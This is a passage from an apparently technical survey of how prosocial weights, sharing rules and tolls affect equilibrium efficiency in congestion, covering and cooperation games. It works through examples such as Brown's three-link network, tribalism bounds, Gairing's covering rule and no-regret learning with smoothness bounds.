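| Degree p | All selfish, compared with the optimum | Half prosocial, compared with all selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 |

With linear delays (p = 1), making half the traffic prosocial can therefore increase total delay by a larger factor than selfishness ever does. This holds for any prosocial share between one third and two thirds. The range widens as delays get steeper, because the index grows in proportion to p while the all-selfish price of anarchy grows only like p/log p.

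Three parallel links are enough to produce the worst case. Half the traffic is a fleet of self-driving cars that may use only links A and B, and the other half is human drivers who may use all three. Link A always takes 1.98, link C always takes 1.02, and link B takes 2x, where x is the share of all traffic on it.

If the fleet is selfish, all its cars take B. A few human drivers join them until B is as slow as C, and the other human drivers take C. Everyone's delay is 1.02.

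If the fleet is prosocial, each car also counts the delay it causes others on B, so it treats B as taking 4x. When B carries at least half the traffic, 4x is at least 2, so the fleet prefers A. But as fleet cars leave B, it gets faster, and human drivers switch to it from C. All the human drivers end up on B with a delay of 1, and the whole fleet on A with a delay of 1.98. The average delay is 1.49, 46% higher than with a selfish fleet. If the human drivers were fully prosocial too, they would stay on C and leave B to the fleet, and the average would be 1.01.

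Brown's version sets the constant delays to 2 and 1, which gives a ratio of exactly 1.5. Drivers are then indifferent between links, and both the good and bad outcomes are equilibria. Changing the constants by 0.02 removes the ties and makes the bad outcome the only equilibrium. So the harm doesn't depend on unlucky tie-breaking, and better coordination among the fleet's cars on where to start would not prevent it.

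In this example, the human drivers gain 0.02 each while each fleet car loses 0.96, and this division is typical. Brown's proof uses a lemma by Sekar and colleagues (2019) that, in series-parallel networks, the selfish drivers as a group are never slower than they would be if everyone were selfish. Any increase in total delay therefore falls on the prosocial drivers. An operator would slow its own passengers without improving traffic overall.

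The result can be different with a few large users. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) gives examples in which two users each route a large flow of traffic, and the one that becomes altruistic ends up with a much better material payoff. A large user's change of route can lead its rivals to respond in ways that benefit it, whereas a single car in Brown's model has no such influence. The paper does not prove this result for a class of networks.

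Brown's bounds also apply to congestion tolls. A toll equal to the delay a driver imposes on others gives a selfish driver the same incentives as α = 1, so a toll that half the drivers ignore can do the same harm as making only half the drivers prosocial.

### Roads that are open to everyone

The three-link example works only because the fleet can't use link C. If it could, its cars would take C instead of A, and the average delay would be 1.01, slightly lower than with a selfish fleet.

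Chen and colleagues proved that adding prosocial drivers lowers the price of anarchy on networks where all links are parallel and open to everyone. Brown and Marden (2017) later showed that the perversity index for these networks is exactly 1, which means that prosocial drivers do no harm on any individual network. *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (Gupta and Banerjee, 2019) calculates the gain for the two roads from the previous section. The average delay is 1 when all drivers are selfish, 0.81 when a quarter of the traffic takes the routes that minimize total delay, and 0.75, the optimum, when half does. Adding more prosocial drivers after that makes no difference.

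Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, extend the good news to series-parallel networks with polynomial delays. They need two conditions:

- Both types of driver can use the same paths.
- Every route through the network is open. Without this condition, part of a series-parallel network can reproduce Braess's paradox, in which an additional road makes everyone slower.

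Under these conditions, replacing selfish drivers with fully prosocial ones never raises the total delay, however many prosocial drivers there already are. This follows from the reverse change, in which a few prosocial drivers become selfish. Prosocial drivers choose the paths on which an extra car adds least to the total delay, so the change shifts traffic to paths on which an extra car adds at least as much, and the total can't fall.

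Brown notes that the 2017 work also contains more complex networks, outside the series-parallel class, on which prosocial drivers do harm even though everyone can use every path.

Even a very small prosocial minority can help in some other settings. *Hydrodynamics of Cooperation and Self-Interest in a Two-Population Occupation Model* (2024) models agents who choose where to settle and whose welfare depends on local crowding. When their choices contain little randomness, selfish agents pack together more densely than is good for them. A very small share of altruists almost eliminates this crowding by settling at the edges of clusters, which makes the clusters spread out. This effect depends on the altruists' position and largely disappears if agents are assumed to mix at random.

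### Choosing a weight without knowing the fleet's share

The number of self-driving cars on a road changes over time, and the operator may not know what share of the traffic its fleet makes up. Hill and Brown (2023), in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, ask which α the fleet should have in that case. They again allow the fleet to have fewer paths than other drivers. When half the traffic has a prosocial weight of α and the rest is selfish, the perversity index is

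1 + αp/2

The three links show where the α comes from. A fully prosocial car will accept a detour that takes almost twice as long as link B, but a car with α = 0.3 will accept one that takes at most 1.3 times as long. A lower weight limits how much time the fleet can waste, but also how much the fleet can improve traffic once most cars belong to it.

Hill and Brown balance the two by choosing the α at which the perversity index for a half-prosocial population equals the price of anarchy when all traffic has that α. Solving their equation for linear delays gives α ≈ 0.29, where both ratios are about 1.14. For delays of degree 4, it gives α ≈ 0.22 and ratios of about 1.43, well below the 2.15 and 3 in the table above.

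This is a compromise between two comparisons, one with the optimum and one with selfish traffic. If selfish traffic is itself inefficient, a population 1.14 times as slow as selfish traffic may be more than 1.14 times as slow as the optimum. The formula is exact only for fleets that make up at most half the traffic. For larger fleets, Hill and Brown prove an upper limit of 1 + αp × (the fleet's share), which is 1.26 for linear delays and a fleet of 90%. They leave open how close the true worst case comes to this limit.

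### When cooperation pays only in large numbers

Hill and colleagues look for the conditions behind such harm in a broader setting. Members of a large population meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators receive R each and two defectors receive P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives S and the defector T. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

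W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P

Selfish agents choose whatever pays them more. Prosocial agents have α = 1, so they choose whatever raises W.

The main theorem is that prosocial agents can lower welfare only if W is convex, which means that each additional cooperator adds more to welfare (or subtracts less) than the one before. If W is concave, it has a single peak, and prosocial agents can't lower welfare because they move the population towards that peak. For example, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2, they cooperate until three quarters of the population does, and the average payoff rises from 2 to 3.125. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section is on the border between the two cases because each additional cooperator adds the same amount, so any number of prosocial agents helps.

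For the harmful case, Hill and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is barely better than mutual defection and cooperating alone is very costly:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 21, 21 | 1, 22 |
| Agent defects | 22, 1 | 20, 20 |

Here the average payoff is W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20, where u is the share of the population that cooperates. It is 20 if everyone defects and 21 if everyone cooperates, but lower for most mixtures in between, with a minimum of 15.99 when u = 17/36, or about 47%. At that point a marginal change in cooperation doesn't affect the total, so prosocial agents are indifferent and the outcome counts as an equilibrium. Since selfish agents always defect, this equilibrium can occur only if at least 47% of the population is prosocial. It produces the 20% loss that Hill and colleagues report, and the 47%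 threshold explains their conclusion that perverse outcomes need a sufficiently large prosocial population.

But agents that adjust their behaviour would not stay there. If slightly more than 47% of the population cooperates, each further cooperator raises welfare, so the other prosocial agents start cooperating too. If slightly less than 47% does, each cooperator lowers welfare, so the prosocial agents stop cooperating. The 20% loss occurs at the point of lowest welfare, and agents that move towards higher welfare would leave that point after the slightest disturbance.

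A second harmful equilibrium does survive disturbances. It appears in the paper's proof but not in its headline figure. If the disturbance increases cooperation, more prosocial agents switch to cooperating until all of them do. When they make up 60% of the population, welfare is then 16.28. A prosocial agent that switched to defecting would lower the total, and a selfish agent that switched to cooperating would lower its own payoff, so neither switches. The prosocial agents receive 13 on average and the selfish ones 21.2, compared with 20 each if everyone defected. As in the traffic example, the loss falls on the prosocial agents.

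This equilibrium is worse than universal defection whenever the prosocial share is between 47% and 94%. Whether agents reach it depends on how many cooperate at the start. With a prosocial share of 60% and selfish agents who always defect, initial cooperation can range from 0 to 60%. If it is below 47%, the population returns to universal defection and loses nothing, but if it is above 47%, the population ends up at 16.28. A designer could prevent the loss in this game by having the prosocial agents start by defecting, but would have to know the payoffs to see that this was right.

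Hill and colleagues' index divides the worst equilibrium with prosocial agents by the best one without them, so in coordination games an index below 1 is not by itself evidence that prosocial agents did any damage. In a Stag Hunt where hunting hare always yields a payoff of 3, and hunting stag yields 4 with a partner and 0 alone, selfish agents can settle at either everyone hunting hare or everyone hunting stag. Both are equilibria, so the index is 3/4 even if the population has no prosocial agents. This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one selfish equilibrium, or in Brown's traffic games, where all selfish equilibria have the same total delay.

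### Agents that are prosocial only towards their own group

An operator might instead reward each of its agents with the total for its own fleet. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (Han, Soloviev and Wang, 2019) studies populations divided into groups in which every agent gives full weight to members of its own group and none to outsiders. The paper's "price of tribalism" is the price of anarchy under the worst division into groups.

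| Class of game | All selfish | All fully prosocial | Prosocial within groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing one of two clubs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joint projects, additive rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint projects, convex rewards | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Atomic congestion, linear delays | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

In the club game, any two agents who join the same club benefit from each other's company. In the project games, each agent divides a fixed amount of effort among projects with particular partners, and both partners in a project receive the same reward.

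In each of these classes, agents that care only about their own group have a worse worst-case guarantee than agents that are selfish or fully prosocial. For example, in a small project game, an agent with one hour to spend can work with an outsider, for a reward of 1.9 each, or with a member of its own group, for a reward of 1 each. A selfish agent compares 1.9 with 1 and chooses the outsider. A fully prosocial agent compares 3.8 with 2 and does the same. But an agent that counts only its group's rewards compares 1.9 with 2 and chooses its fellow member, so the total is 2 instead of 3.8. Han and colleagues use a reward of 2 for the outside project, which makes the agent indifferent and the ratio between the two totals exactly 2. They also show that the bad outcomes in project games remain stable even if all the members of a group can change their plans together.

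Congestion games work in a similar way. Suppose an agent shares a slow server with an outsider, and each has a delay of 4. On a faster server, another member of the agent's group and another outsider each have a delay of 2. If the agent moved there, all three users would have a delay of 3, and the outsider left behind would have a delay of 2:

| | Delay now | Delay if the agent moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
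| The agent | 4 | 3 |
| Member of its group | 2 | 3 |
| Outsider on the slow server | 4 | 2 |
| Outsider on the fast server | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |

A selfish agent would move to reduce its own delay, and a fully prosocial agent would move to reduce the total. An agent that counts only its group has no reason to move, because the gain of 1 and the loss of 1 cancel. Han and colleagues connect many such servers in a tree, with two agents from different groups on each server except those at the bottom. If every agent moved down one level, almost every server would have a single user, at a quarter of the total cost. With ten levels of agents, the ratio is at least 3.1, and it approaches 4 as the tree grows.

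The limit of 4 holds for any division into groups, including one fleet among selfish individuals. The games that approach this limit have two groups, each loyal to its own members, so they resemble two competing fleets more than a single fleet in ordinary traffic.

The price of anarchy can be even higher when patterns of concern are looser, as in the friendship model of the previous section. In these games with "social context", one agent may care about a second, and the second about a third, without the first caring about the third. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2013) proved that the price of anarchy for such games is at most 7 in linear congestion games. Rahn and Schäfer lowered this bound to 17/3 and showed that it is exact, compared with 4 for agents that care about their own group.

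## Theorems on the best reward terms when the designer knows the game

A designer who controls every agent and wants only the highest possible total might give each agent the full team reward. In atomic congestion games, this raises the price of anarchy to 3, from 2.5 for selfish agents. Some theorists therefore fix a class of games and look for the reward whose worst equilibrium comes closest to the optimum.

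### Marginal-contribution rewards

One alternative to full team reward pays each agent only for the difference its presence makes. If W is social welfare,

reward of agent i = W(all agents' actions) − W(the same actions with agent i removed)

Agent i cannot affect the second term, so when it changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as W does. It therefore has the same incentives as under full team reward, and the equilibria are the same. In Rahn and Schäfer's social contribution games, the costs already have this form.

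Engineers call this a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility", after the film, because it resembles the change in welfare if the agent "had never existed" (*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*).

The difference reward's advantage over full team reward lies in learning, because subtracting what the others would have achieved anyway removes much of the noise that hides an agent's own effect on a shared score. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* measures this by comparing how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own actions and to everyone else's, and finds that the difference reward can be far easier to learn from. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the designer can substitute any fixed action for the agent's real one, instead of removing the agent, and the incentives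 stay aligned with the total.

None of this removes a bad equilibrium. For that, the designer needs a reward with different incentives.

### Covering games

Suppose each agent picks one site to watch from its own list. Each site has a value, and welfare is the total value of the sites that at least one agent watches. The designer chooses a sharing rule f, and each of the j agents at a site worth v receives v × f(j). The marginal-contribution rule is f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for any larger j, since an agent adds nothing to a site that someone else is already watching. Under equal sharing, f(j) = 1/j.

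Two small games show how these rules fail in opposite ways. In the first, agent 1 can watch site A (worth 10) or site B (worth 9), and agent 2 can watch site A or site C (worth 1). In the second, each agent can watch site A (worth 10) or site D (worth 4).

| | Optimum | Equilibria with marginal contribution | Equilibria with equal sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First game | 19 | 11 and 19 | 19 |
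| Second game | 14 | 14 | 10 |

In the first game, suppose agent 1 is at A and agent 2 is at C, for a total of 11. With marginal contribution, neither agent moves, because agent 1 would lose 1 by moving to B and agent 2 would get nothing for joining A. With equal sharing, agent 2 joins A because half of 10 is more than 1, and the total falls to 10. Agent 1 now gets only 5 at A, so it leaves for B, and the total rises to 19. Equal sharing reaches the optimum because it rewards agent 2 for a move that temporarily lowers the total, which an agent that cares only about the total would refuse to make.

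In the second game, the same willingness to crowd does harm. An agent gets 4 for watching D alone but 5 for half of A, so both agents end up at A and nobody watches D.

*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives exact guarantees for any rule in which f does not increase with j. If no site can attract more than two agents, equal sharing guarantees two thirds of the optimum, more than any other rule, and marginal contribution guarantees half.

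With larger crowds, equal sharing also drops to half. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, derives the rule with the best guarantee. When the designer doesn't know how many agents might share a site, the rule starts at f(1) = 1 and continues with

f(j + 1) = j × f(j) − 1/(e − 1)

where e is about 2.718. Each of two agents then gets 0.418 of the site's value, each of three gets 0.254, and each of four gets 0.180. Every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%, which is a price of anarchy of 1.58. Gairing proves that no rule based only on the number of agents at a site can guarantee more. Even a central planner can't guarantee more with any fast algorithm, unless P = NP.

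Two agents at one site together receive only 84% of its value. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a designer of artificial agents doesn't need to make rewards add up to welfare. The shortfall would be awkward if the rewards were real money to divide.

The agents still have to find an equilibrium. Gairing shows that when site values are modest whole numbers, a slightly altered reward rule lets agents get close to the 63% guarantee in a reasonable number of moves, with one agent at a time switching to improve its own reward. When values are arbitrary and agents can choose sets of sites, finding an equilibrium belongs to a family of search problems with no known fast solution.

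### Prosocial weights in covering games

Suppose the agents' material payoffs are equal shares of each site's value, and the designer gives every agent a prosocial weight of α. An agent alone at a site still counts its full value. When j > 1 agents share a site, each counts only (1 − α)/j of the value, because its presence adds nothing to the total. The weight therefore acts like a sharing rule with f(1) = 1 and f(j) = (1 − α)/j for j > 1.

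When any number of agents can share a site, the formula of Ramaswamy and colleagues gives this rule a guarantee of

1 / (1 + the larger of (1 + α)/2 and 1 − α)

The guarantee is 50% at α = 0, rises to 60% at α = 1/3, and falls back to 50% at α = 1. A moderate weight is better than either extreme, though still worse than Gairing's rule. The 60% guarantee is consistent with the constant price of anarchy of 2 for valid utility games, because that class also contains games with other payoff rules.

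If no site can attract more than two agents, the guarantee is 2/(3 + α), so any positive weight lowers it. Yet in both small games above, the optimum is the only equilibrium for every weight between 0.2 and 0.8. In the second game, agents still crowd onto A when the weight is below 0.2, and in the first, agent 2 won't join A when the weight is above 0.8.

### The trade-off between worst and best equilibrium

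Under Gairing's rule, even the best equilibrium may achieve only 63% of the optimum, whereas marginal contribution always makes the optimum an equilibrium. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that any sharing rule that guarantees more than half the optimum in the worst equilibrium cannot also guarantee that the best equilibrium is optimal.

Their formulas show why. A worst-case guarantee of a fraction g of the optimum requires f(2) to be at least 2 − 1/g, so that a second agent is willing to join an occupied site, as in the first game. But the guarantee for the best equilibrium is at most 1/(1 + f(2)), because a high f(2) also draws agents away from less valuable sites, as in the second game. A worst-case guarantee of 60% therefore requires f(2) to be at least 1/3, which limits the best-equilibrium guarantee to 75%. A rule that gives each of two agents one third of the value, and gives three or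 more agents nothing, achieves both guarantees. Above a worst-case guarantee of 62.5%, the conditions for three or more agents are stricter than the condition on f(2), and the two guarantees are equal at 63%.

| Reward | Worst equilibrium achieves at least | Best equilibrium achieves at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sharing (α = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Equal sharing with α = 1/3 | 60% | 60% |
| One third each for two agents, nothing for more | 60% | 75% |
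| Marginal contribution or full team reward | 50% | 100% |
| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |
| Switching rule | 63% | 100% |

The switching rule in the last row avoids the trade-off by using more information. Among the sites no other agent is watching, each agent compares the most valuable one it could take itself with the most valuable one it could help fill by displacing others. If the second is worth more, the agent's reward follows Gairing's rule. Otherwise, it follows marginal contribution. In the first small game, agent 2 can take C itself, but it can also free agent 1 to fill the more valuable B, so Gairing's rule applies and agent 2 moves to A. In the second game, neither agent can help fill a better site by displacing the other, so marginal contribution applies and they spread out. Ramaswamy and colleagues leave open whether less information would be enough.

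### Optimal tolls in congestion games

A toll is another term that a designer can add to an agent's reward, and no money has to change hands. The marginal-cost toll charges each user of a link for the delay it causes the others. With x users and a delay of ℓ(x), it is

(x − 1) × (ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1))

This is the marginal-contribution reward for congestion games, so its equilibria are those of α = 1. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) confirm that this reward has a price of anarchy of 3 when delays are linear. They also compute the toll with the lowest price of anarchy among "local" tolls, which depend only on a link's own delay function and current number of users.

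The table shows the delay an agent perceives on a link whose true delay equals its number of users. Each row is rescaled so that a lone user perceives a delay of 1, which doesn't affect the agents' choices. The last row comes from Paccagnan and colleagues' recursion for the optimal toll.

| | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users | 4 users | Price of anarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No toll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
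| Marginal-cost toll (α = 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Fixed toll of 0.6 (α = −0.375) | 1 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 2.88 | 2.155 |
| Optimal local toll | 1 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.58 | 2.012 |

Prosocial agents perceive crowding as worse than selfish agents do, while the optimal toll and the fixed toll both make agents perceive it as milder. On this link, the fixed toll gives agents exactly the same incentives as the mild spite that Kleer and Schäfer found to have the best worst-case guarantee. As in covering games, agents that mind crowding less are harder to trap in a bad outcome because they will make moves that get in others' way.

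In the six-link network from the section on worst-case theorems, for example, switching to the short route would cut one agent's delay by 0.5 but increase the other two agents' combined delay by 1. A marginal-cost toll charges the agent for that increase, so the agent doesn't switch. A fixed toll of 0.6 times a link's delay for a lone user adds 0.9 on each slow link. The short route has one fewer slow link, so switching now saves the agent 1.4 in delay and tolls, and the agent switches.

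With steeper delays, the gap between the tolls grows:

| Highest power of traffic in the delay | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Optimal local toll | Global toll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.155 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 57.4 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 15 |
| 4 | 268 | 391 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 52 |

The global tolls come from earlier work and may depend on the whole network and on every user's origin and destination. With linear delays, this extra information lowers the price of anarchy by less than 1%. Paccagnan and colleagues also show that no local toll can guarantee a price of anarchy below 2.012, even if each agent only chooses one of several identical machines.

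These guarantees cover only the worst equilibrium. The marginal-cost toll still makes the optimum an equilibrium, whereas under mild spite even the best equilibrium can have twice the optimal cost. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how their optimal toll affects the best equilibrium.

How well full team reward works also depends on the number of agents. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a result that the marginal-cost toll becomes optimal as the number of agents on a fixed network grows, much as full team reward is optimal in nonatomic games. The inefficiency in their own worst cases doesn't shrink this way because the network can change with the number of agents. Full team reward is therefore a safer choice for thousands of cars on one city's roads than for ten robots in a warehouse.

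### The selfishness level

A designer who prefers to keep the simple weighted sum can use Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, the measure from the first section that gives the smallest weight that makes an optimum an equilibrium. In the second covering game with equal sharing, an agent that leaves D for A gains 1 while the total falls by 4. The selfishness level is therefore 1/4, which corresponds to α = 0.2, the same threshold as before.

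The selfishness level ignores bad equilibria, so a weight above it is not always safe. Raising the weight can never make the optimum unstable, but it can create a worse equilibrium where the agents can get stuck. In the first covering game with equal sharing, the selfishness level is 0, but the outcome worth 11 also becomes an equilibrium once α reaches 0.8.

The selfishness level also doesn't measure how much welfare the agents lose. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, some game has both. Agents can therefore end up in a very bad equilibrium when the incentive to defect is small, or in one almost as good as the optimum when it is large.

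### What each method requires

| Method | Payoff or cost functions | Number of agents | Feasible actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full team reward | only the total achieved | not needed | not needed |
| Marginal contribution, covering | value of the agent's site | whether anyone else is there | not needed |
| Gairing's rule | value of the agent's site | number at the site; a known maximum improves the guarantee | not needed |
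| Switching rule | also the values of unwatched sites | number at the site and the maximum | lists of the agents it might displace |
| Fixed local toll | the link's delay function | not needed | not needed |
| Marginal-cost or optimal local toll | the link's delay function | number on the link | not needed |
| Global toll | every link's delay function | all agents | every agent's routes |
| Selfishness level | all agents' payoffs | all agents | every possible deviation from the optimum |

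The table lists what the designer or the reward signal needs. Most of these methods work without a full description of the game. Ramaswamy and colleagues require the designer to choose a sharing rule before knowing the agents, the sites or their values. The selfishness level is the most demanding, because the designer must first find an optimum. A designer who has found one and controls every agent could assign each agent its part directly.

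Even the least demanding of the specialised rewards requires the designer to know the class of game. The congestion tolls are designed for games where each extra user slows the others down. These theorems therefore don't support using the tolls on the two data links, where each extra user makes a link cheaper for the rest.

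## Theory of learning agents: do worst-case bounds predict what they reach?

The price of anarchy describes agents that have already reached an equilibrium. Learning agents don't start in one, change their behaviour as rewards come in, and may never settle. Chen and colleagues take this objection seriously, because computing an equilibrium can be too hard for any realistic agent. But many of their bounds also cover learners that never reach an equilibrium, because the proofs assume much less than equilibrium.

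### No-regret learning

Suppose the agents play the same game every day. An agent's regret compares what it paid with what it would have paid by sticking to one strategy while the others behaved exactly as they did:

regret = total cost paid − total cost of the best single strategy in hindsight

A no-regret algorithm has regret per day that shrinks to zero or below over time. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) points out that many known algorithms achieve this even against adversaries. One of them, multiplicative weights, assigns each strategy a probability and each day shifts probability towards the strategies that would have cost less.

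If every agent has no regret, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to a single strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but there are others. For example, suppose both agents in the two-link game use X on even days and Y on odd days. Each agent's cost averages 2 a day. It would average 2.25 if that agent used X every day and 3.75 if it used Y every day, so neither agent has any regret, even though they spend half their days in the bad equilibrium.

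### Smoothness

Roughgarden (2009) noticed that many price-of-anarchy proofs have the same structure. Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the optimum. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

sum over agents of (the agent's cost if it alone switches from s to its part in s*) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s)

If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to its part in the optimum, so each agent's current cost is at most its cost after the switch. Adding these inequalities gives C(s) ≤ λ × C(s*) + μ × C(s). When μ is below 1, this rearranges to

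C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*)

*Learning in Games* (2016) gives λ and μ for selfish agents with linear delays. In atomic congestion games, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the price-of-anarchy bound is 2.5. In nonatomic games, λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 1.33.

The proof uses the equilibrium only to show that no agent would do better by switching to its strategy in the optimum. That strategy is fixed, so a no-regret learner satisfies the same inequality on average, with an error that vanishes over time. Summing over agents and days gives the same bound on the average cost of the whole history, whether or not play converges.

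Chen and colleagues had to change the condition for prosocial agents, who respond to one set of costs while the designer cares about another. A prosocial agent stays where it is if

own cost now ≤ own cost after switching + α × (change in the others' total cost)

They therefore put the right-hand side of this inequality into the sum that defines smoothness. The left-hand sides still add up to the total material cost, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. For agents that share one α, their proofs give these values:

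| Class of game | λ | μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic congestion, linear delays | (5 + 4α)/3 | (1 − α)/3 |
| Fair cost sharing, n agents | n | α |
| Nonatomic congestion, linear delays | 1 | (1 − α)²/4 |
| Nonatomic congestion, general delays | 1 | 1 − α |

Dividing λ by 1 − μ gives the bounds in the earlier table. In cost sharing, μ rises with α because the cost that an agent would shift to the others by leaving grows with the cost of the current outcome.

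All these bounds apply to no-regret learners, as does the constant bound of 2 for valid utility games. Blum and colleagues (2008) had already shown that, in repeated valid utility games, the bound of 2 still holds when players who behave arbitrarily are added. Chen and colleagues conclude that the bound does not improve if those players are altruists.

Some of the smoothness bounds also allow agents to have different weights. In atomic congestion games with linear delays, if the highest weight is h and the lowest is l, the bound is

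(5 + 2h + 2l)/(2 − h + 2l)

The bound is 7 for a mixture of selfish and fully prosocial agents, although Chen and colleagues do not show that any game reaches it. They prove that, in any class of games, the smoothness bound is worst for some combination in which every agent's weight is 0 or 1.

The encouraging bound for atomic single-resource games holds only for pure equilibria, so it doesn't carry over to no-regret learning. The same is true of a similar bound for mixtures of selfish and fully prosocial jobs, (4 − 2q)/(3 − q), where q is the prosocial share. The jobs that pick machines at random have no regret at any α, yet their delay is almost twice the optimum, so no-regret learning alone does not guarantee the benefit of prosocial weights in these games.

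### What a no-regret guarantee leaves open

An agent can have no regret and still behave in a way that no sensible agent would choose. Suppose two robots score points for meeting at one of two doors, and each can walk fast or slowly. A robot that makes the meeting gets 3 points if it walked fast and 2 if it walked slowly. A robot that misses it gets 0.5 if it walked fast and 0 if it walked slowly, so walking fast is always better. Now suppose both robots alternate between the doors in step and always walk slowly, for 2 points a day each. A robot that instead always walked fast to the same door would get 3 on half the days and 0.5 on the others, an average of 1.75. Neither robot therefore has any regret, though each would earn one more point a day by walking fast to the same meetings.

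Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret algorithms that converge to play in which agents use only strictly dominated strategies. The smoothness bounds still hold for such play, so they have to allow for learners much stranger than the ones a designer is likely to build, and may be loose for that reason.

They also object to measuring inefficiency as a ratio. Learning depends on the differences between an agent's options, so adding a constant to all of its costs does not change its behaviour, but it can change the ratio enormously. If each agent on the two data links received a subsidy of 1.4 a day whatever it did, the total cost would be 0.2 in the good equilibrium and 2.2 in the bad one. The ratio would rise from 1.67 to 11, although the difference in total cost would still be 2 a day. Piliouras and colleagues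 prove that the price of anarchy in linear congestion games becomes unbounded if the delay formulas may contain negative constants, even if every actual delay is positive.

### How often learners reach the bad outcome

A worst-case ratio does not reflect how likely the worst case is. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) propose a measure that does. They use replicator dynamics, a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights in which a strategy's probability grows when its expected payoff exceeds the agent's current average. They prove that, in congestion games with linear delays and in networks of coordination games, this process converges from every starting point and almost no starting points lead to unstable equilibria.

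Each remaining equilibrium has a basin of attraction whose size can be calculated or bounded. The average price of anarchy weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin, which is equivalent to choosing the agents' initial probabilities at random and averaging over where they end up. This average always lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

Their main example is a game in which two agents get 1 each if both choose A, w each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is w, which has no upper limit. The average price of anarchy is at most 1.09 at w = 10, and at the least favourable w it is still only between 1.15 and 1.21. Raising w makes the bad equilibrium relatively worse, but it also shrinks the set of starting points that lead to it, because an agent will try B for the larger payoff even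 when the other seems unlikely to choose it.

The two data links work the same way. An agent saves 3.5 by matching the other on X and 0.5 by matching it on Y, and since only these differences affect learning, the game behaves like one with w = 7. About 5% of starting points lead to the expensive link. The average total cost is then about 3.1 a day, or 1.03 times the optimum, compared with 1.67 in the worst equilibrium. (A prosocial weight of 0.5 raises the share of bad starting points to about 21%.)

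But the Stag Hunt that Panageas and Piliouras analyse is much less reassuring. Two stag hunters get 5 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter gets 4 while the stag hunter gets nothing. They calculate that 74% of starting points lead to both players hunting hare. Weighting the payoffs by the size of these basins gives an average welfare of about 5.6 out of a possible 10, or an average price of anarchy of 1.79 against a worst case of 2.5. The basins are the same size as in the coordination game with w = 2, but here the larger one leads to the worse equilibrium. The average price of anarchy in their coordination games is therefore low because the more rewarding choice in those games is also the safer one.

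More agents can make a bad equilibrium almost unreachable. In the cost-sharing game with ten agents, α = 0.5 and a price of 15 for facility B, all ten can get stuck on B even though A is far cheaper. But an agent prefers A whenever there is more than a 30% chance that at least one of the other nine is using it. If the agents' initial probabilities are random, this condition holds for all ten in all but about two in a billion cases, and they then move to A together. If they instead start with a habit of using B, for example with each having only a 3% chance of choosing A, all ten learn to avoid A.

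Jobs that learn by replicator dynamics also almost never reach the equilibrium in which they choose machines at random. That equilibrium ruled out a better guarantee for no-regret learners in general. Panageas and Piliouras show that, with as many identical machines as jobs, almost every starting point leads to one job per machine. They prove this for selfish jobs, but a shared prosocial weight α only multiplies the differences between machines by 1 + α, so prosocial jobs follow the same paths faster.

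### Whether the worst cases are unstable

Piliouras and colleagues prove a stronger result about the examples used to show that the selfish bounds for congestion games are exact. Under natural learning dynamics, almost no starting points lead to the bad pure equilibria in these examples. In some textbook constructions, learners that start anywhere near the bad equilibrium move away from it.

The instability comes from how theorists build such examples. To reach the exact bound, they adjust the delays until an agent in the bad outcome is indifferent about leaving. In the six-link network, for instance, a prosocial agent with α = 0.5 saves 0.5 by switching routes and counts the harm to others as exactly 0.5.

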